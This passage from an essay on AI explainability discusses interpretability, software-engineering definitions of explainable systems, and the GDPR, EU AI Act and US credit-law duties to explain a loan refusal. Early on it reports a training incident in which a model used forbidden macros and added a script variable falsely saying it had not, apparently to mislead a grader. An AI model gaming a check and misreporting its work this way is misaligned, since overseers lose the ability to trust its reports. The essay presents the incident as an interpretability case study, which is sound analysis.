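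Lindsey gives several reasons why safety work needs interpretability now. One is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which is making their stated reasons less useful for catching problems. Another is that, after several incidents of unwanted behaviour, investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which factors in its situation drove the decision. These are different questions, and while a description of an activation is directly relevant to the first, answering the second requires changing the factors and running the model again.

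Both come up in a case Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take from the training of another model, Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway, and added a variable to the script indicating that it hadn't. Nothing in its written output explained why. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

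Bromberger's definition left out questions about purpose like this one, which a user might also ask about a chatbot's false source. The descriptions suggest an answer here. In the case of the rigged tool, by contrast, they mentioned deception only at the word where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy without planning to deceive. To test the answer about the variable, someone could remove every sign of a grader from the task and run the model again. If the variable disappeared, the signs of a grader had made a difference. A circuit analysis could then try to show how they led to that line of the script.

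## Writing an explainability requirement

Unlike a researcher, our loan applicant can't change the inputs and run the model again, so what she learns about the refusal depends largely on what the lender is required to tell her. Engineers write such requirements into specifications, and legislators write them into laws.

### How engineers define an explainable system

Software engineers treat explainability as a non-functional requirement, a quality a system must have, such as security or speed, rather than a task it must perform. Köhl, Baum and colleagues (2019) observe in *Explainability as a Non-Functional Requirement* that people who demand explainability often don't make clear what they mean by it.

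Two of the same researchers, Bohlender and Köhl (2019), had already proposed a definition in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems*. Under their definition, something explains an aspect of a system to a group of people if and only if taking it in makes any representative member of the group understand that aspect. A system is explainable if somebody or something can produce such an explanation, such as the system itself, another program, or an engineer who writes a manual. A system is therefore explainable only in a certain respect and to certain people.

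Köhl and colleagues give the example of a satnav that sends a driver off the motorway and back on at the next junction because it has received a message about an accident. The log of traffic messages might explain the detour to an engineer, but most drivers couldn't read it. A symbol on the map at the site of the accident would explain it to them. Köhl and colleagues also add a context to the definition, which makes sense because an explanation that works in a parked car may be useless at high speed.

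Later definitions keep this structure but change what the information must do. Chazette, Brunotte and Speith (2021) require it to enable the addressee to understand the aspect. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, require only that it contribute to understanding, but they also want the contribution to be measurable and the information to be provably correct.

Suppose the lender's contract with its software supplier requires the system to explain its decisions to applicants. An engineer can check that every refusal produces a letter, that the letter arrives on time, and that its sentences are short. It is harder to check that applicants understand the decision. Bohlender and Köhl suggest testing understanding by what people can do afterwards, such as find and fix a bug, because they insist that feeling one has understood isn't enough. They also recognise that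 an engineer who receives a ready-made fix can repair the bug without understanding it.

The bigger gap is in the word "aspect". *Explanations in Everyday Software Systems* (2024) points out that Chazette and colleagues give examples of aspects but don't define which ones a system should explain. The supplement to their literature review, *Supplementary Material for Journal Article "Explainable Software Systems"*, reports the aspects they found in 229 publications, including a system's reasoning, intentions and decisions, and about 40 measures of a good explanation, from correctness to persuasiveness. "The decision to refuse her" is an aspect, but it only names a topic. An engineer who knows the topic and the audience still can't tell whether the letter should compare the applicant with the average applicant or with her brother. Bohlender and Köhl write that questions in ordinary language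 are imprecise, and leave it to future research to find a better way of describing what somebody doesn't understand.

Leue and colleagues rightly demand correctness, but their test is whether an explanation can be deduced from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. This repeats the old deductive account and its fault. The auditor who worked out the applicant's debt from her score also used a correct model, but that deduction did not explain the debt.

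*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) makes a useful addition by including the purpose of the explanation. It defines a model as explainable if there exists an accurate representation of it, in a language the audience understands, that meets this purpose. But the representation only has to exist, so a lender could satisfy the definition without ever sending anyone a letter explaining a decision. Bohlender and Köhl avoid this problem by requiring a means of producing the explanation.

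### Three legal duties

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted those words in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached her score, Dun & Bradstreet replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

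An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was inadequate. To enforce the ruling, a court in Vienna needed to know exactly what the firm must hand over. Its expert listed the required items: the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also asked for scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the explanation.

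The CJEU answered with a standard instead of a list. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The Court added that the Vienna judges could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. If the firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

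So the explanation has to be true of what the firm did. But several changes to our applicant's figures would each have got her the loan, and the judgment doesn't determine which of them the lender has to mention.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output, including those where a person makes the final choice. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the person affected has a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

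"Main elements" could mean the facts that made a difference or the grounds that justify the decision. The article also gives no purpose for the explanations. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that they must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

It is also unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) gives the date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The law firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses affected. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so it has presumably applied since August 2026. However,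 the postponed rules include those for classifying systems as high-risk, so a lender could argue that until they apply, it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover.

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, an applicant who is refused credit is entitled to the specific, principal reasons. The regulation expressly rules out failure to achieve a qualifying score as a sufficient reason. So "Because your score was below 0" does not meet the legal requirement, even though it roughly satisfies Bromberger's definition and does well on van Fraassen's screening-off test.

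The regulation's official commentary goes further than either European text by addressing what the applicant should be compared with. Under it, a lender can identify the factors on which her points fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Compared with all applicants, our applicant's main shortfall is again in credit history. But if those who only just passed averaged 6 points for income, 3 for credit history and −9 for debt, her scores of 6, 2 and −12 put her main shortfall in debt. The lender doesn't have to tell her which average it used or how a factor counted against her. For example, the commentary allows "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence".

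| Part of the question | GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | How the firm used her data to get this result | The AI system's role, and the decision | The refusal |
| Contrast | A different result, not specified | Open | Either of two groups, at the lender's choice |
| Kind of reason | Procedure and principles | Open | Factors the lender actually considered or scored |
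| Audience | The person whose data it is | The person affected | The applicant |
| Standard | True, concise, intelligible, enough to contest the decision | Clear and meaningful | Accurate, specific, the principal reasons |

None of the three duties specifies all five parts. The European duties are strongest on the audience's needs and weakest on the contrast, while the American duty is nearly the reverse. A letter could meet the American legal standard and still leave an applicant with no idea what to do about "length of residence".

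### Why require an explanation at all?

Some philosophers think that high-stakes systems need only be reliable. They argue that requiring explainability harms patients if the explainable system is less accurate and misses more diseases. Part of Buijsman's (2026) reply, in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, also appeals to outcomes. Buijsman argues that systems should be judged by the quality of the final decision, and that people often use accurate systems badly.

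In one experiment he cites, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time, compared with 55.5% for people without help, because they usually stuck to their own opinion when the system disagreed. In another, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

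Explanations might not fix this. Buijsman concedes that feature attributions and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in most experiments, though explanations designed to make an output easier to check have reduced over-reliance in a few. He also argues that explanations improve outcomes by helping people find and correct mistakes. He accepts reasons that don't depend on outcomes too, namely that people should be able to speak up for themselves, plan their lives, and hold those with power over them to account.

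These reasons call for different questions, so a requirement that doesn't state its reason is likely to get the wrong question answered. If the lender wants its loan officers to rely on the model only when it is right, they need grounds for refusing this applicant that they can check against the file. If the aim is to correct mistakes, a developer needs to know what in the training or mechanism produced a wrong output instead of the right one. An applicant planning her next application needs to know what she can change, but to contest this refusal she needs the reasoning behind it. Someone who doubts that the lender should use the model at all may get more from its aims, error rates and appeals procedure than from an explanation of one refusal. Buijsman agrees that such information helps people challenge a system as a whole, but not an individual decision.

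He concludes that the final decision is what needs explaining, and that organisations can sometimes explain it even when they use a model nobody can explain. One health insurer lets a model approve claims and sends those it doesn't approve to employees, who assess them without the model's help. An employee can then explain each rejection without mentioning the model.

The lender could copy this arrangement, and it would work well for "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" but less well for "Why did you refuse me and not my brother?" The model approved the applicant's brother automatically. If the employee who refused her would have refused him too, their different outcomes are due to the model, and the employee can't explain them.

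### The loan requirement, written twice

Here is a requirement for the lender in the form of a list. The system must answer these questions from applicants in plain language:

1. What information about me did you use?
2. Why was I refused?
3. What would have got me the loan?
4. How reliable is the system?
5. Who can correct a mistake?

The alternative is to specify each question by its five parts. Two such specifications might look like this:

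| Part | What would have changed the decision | Why debt counts so heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | The model refused this application | The model takes off three points for each unit of debt |
| Contrast | It approved the application | It takes off two |
| Kind of reason | Figures in the file on which the decision depended | The data and procedure that set the weight |
| Audience | Applicants with no training in finance or statistics | The regulator's statisticians |
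| Standard | For every figure that could have reversed the decision by itself, the letter gives the smallest change that would have done so, to the nearest hundredth. In a trial, nine out of ten applicants can use the letter to predict the effect of changing one figure. | The lender shows that, on the past loans it used for training, a weight of two fits the repayment record less well than three. |

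Under the left-hand specification, the applicant's letter would read: "You would have got the loan with an income of 5, a credit history of 6 or a debt of 2.66, if nothing else had changed."

The second question on the list has at least the four readings given at the start, and the third doesn't make clear which changes count. The specification removes these ambiguities, but others remain. The phrase "if nothing else had changed" is clear to a programmer, but an applicant who sells her shop to pay off her debt may not realise that her income has changed too. Other items on the list, such as who can correct a mistake, are clear enough without a contrast class.

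**Testability.** A tester with the list has to accept "Because of your debt", and probably "Because your score was too low", since both are true answers to a question in those words. A tester with the specification can run the model with each of the three changes. She would even catch a rounding error. A debt of 2.67 gives a score of −0.01, so a letter giving that figure would fail. The trial with applicants needs more judgement, because somebody has to choose the participants and the pass mark, but it tests whether applicants can use the letter rather than whether they liked it.

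The list is cheap to produce because a team can write it after a few interviews and turn it into a checklist. But each specification needs decisions from lawyers and engineers, access to the exact version of the model that made the decision, and sometimes a trial. Five questions for three audiences could require 15 specifications. Chazette and colleagues' supplement lists development cost as a drawback of explainability, citing seven publications. Vague requirements also cost money, but later, and other people may pay. More than five years after the first Austrian ruling, the Vienna court was still finding out what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell its customer.

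The list handles unforeseen questions better than one might expect. If the applicant asks why the lender approved her brother and not her, she can argue that this is part of "Why was I refused?" The specification rules that out because it contrasts her refusal with the approval of her own application. An answer would also reveal something about her brother's finances, so in Europe a regulator or court might have to decide how much she may learn. Neither version provides for this. But anyone with the five parts to hand can at least write the new question down quickly. The topic is the same, the contrast is her brother's approval, and the kind of reason is a difference between the two files that affected the result.

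### Three ways to choose

The best argument for a plain list is that it begins with the people who need the explanations. For *Attention to Context Is What xAI Needs*, Patel (2026) interviewed 26 people, including pedestrians, first responders, lawyers and AI developers, about Tesla cars whose Autopilot disengaged shortly before they hit stationary emergency vehicles. She turned their questions into requirements for explanation methods, and concluded that the recipient's needs should take priority in deciding whether an explanation is adequate. She could not have learned what a firefighter wants to know about Autopilot from any theory of why-questions. A list is also easy to extend, and it is probably all that anyone should write for a museum's image search, where a bad explanation does little harm.

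The argument for theory is that suppliers will answer the easiest question a requirement's wording allows. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2026) separates "How did the algorithm decide?" from "Why does this make sense?" and proposes systems that answer the second for practitioners such as nurses. A nurse who has to act on a recommended dose needs to know whether it makes medical sense. But a language model could write her a convincing medical rationale that had nothing to do with how the system arrived at the dose. A hospital that had asked only for "an explanation of the recommendation" would have no grounds for complaint. To rule this out, the hospital has to specify which kind of reason it wants, and it won't think to do that unless it knows there is more than one kind.

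A list of questions with a specification for each important one combines these advantages, and it seems the best of the three for loans, medical decisions and similar cases. Users supply the questions, and whoever writes the requirement has to choose openly between readings of the important ones before a dispute arises. For example, a lender that wants to compare people with the average applicant has to put that in writing, where a regulator can object.

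The main danger of a precise requirement is that a lender could refuse to answer any question outside the 15 specifications. The remedy is to also keep a general duty, such as the CJEU's standard that an explanation must let people contest the decision, and a procedure for adding questions. The general duty covers questions nobody foresaw, and with the specifications most applicants don't have to litigate over that duty.

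### One theory or a shared form?

Defenders of lists may suspect that they still need the theory of explanation they wanted to avoid. If every item on a list needs a kind of reason and a standard, perhaps someone has to settle what explanation is before anyone can write a requirement.

The loan example suggests that the three specifications can have the same five headings without sharing an account of what makes an answer correct. Woodward's test of changing one factor at a time suits the question about what would have changed the decision. Answering the question about the weight requires evidence about training. If the applicant asked whether it was fair to refuse her, the answer would need a moral or legal standard, which no experiment on the model could supply. People who disagree about whether justifications are explanations can still agree on what the lender must provide.

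The headings aren't entirely neutral. Ruben and Temple would put the contrast into the topic, and Cross would want to allow true foils. A form can accommodate both views, but it can't settle whether an explanation has to be true or, as Páez would have it, only has to work, so whoever writes the standard must decide.

A shared form is also too permissive by itself, as van Fraassen's theory was. A lender could define both the kind of reason and the standard by what its own explanation software reports, and every letter would then pass. The form therefore needs at least a rule that there must be a way to show an answer is wrong without relying on the method that produced it. Running the model is enough to check the figures in the applicant's letter. An appeals panel can test a justification by checking the facts and then judging whether they are acceptable grounds for a refusal. This rule is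 much weaker than a theory of explanation, and Hempel, Woodward and van Fraassen could all accept it.
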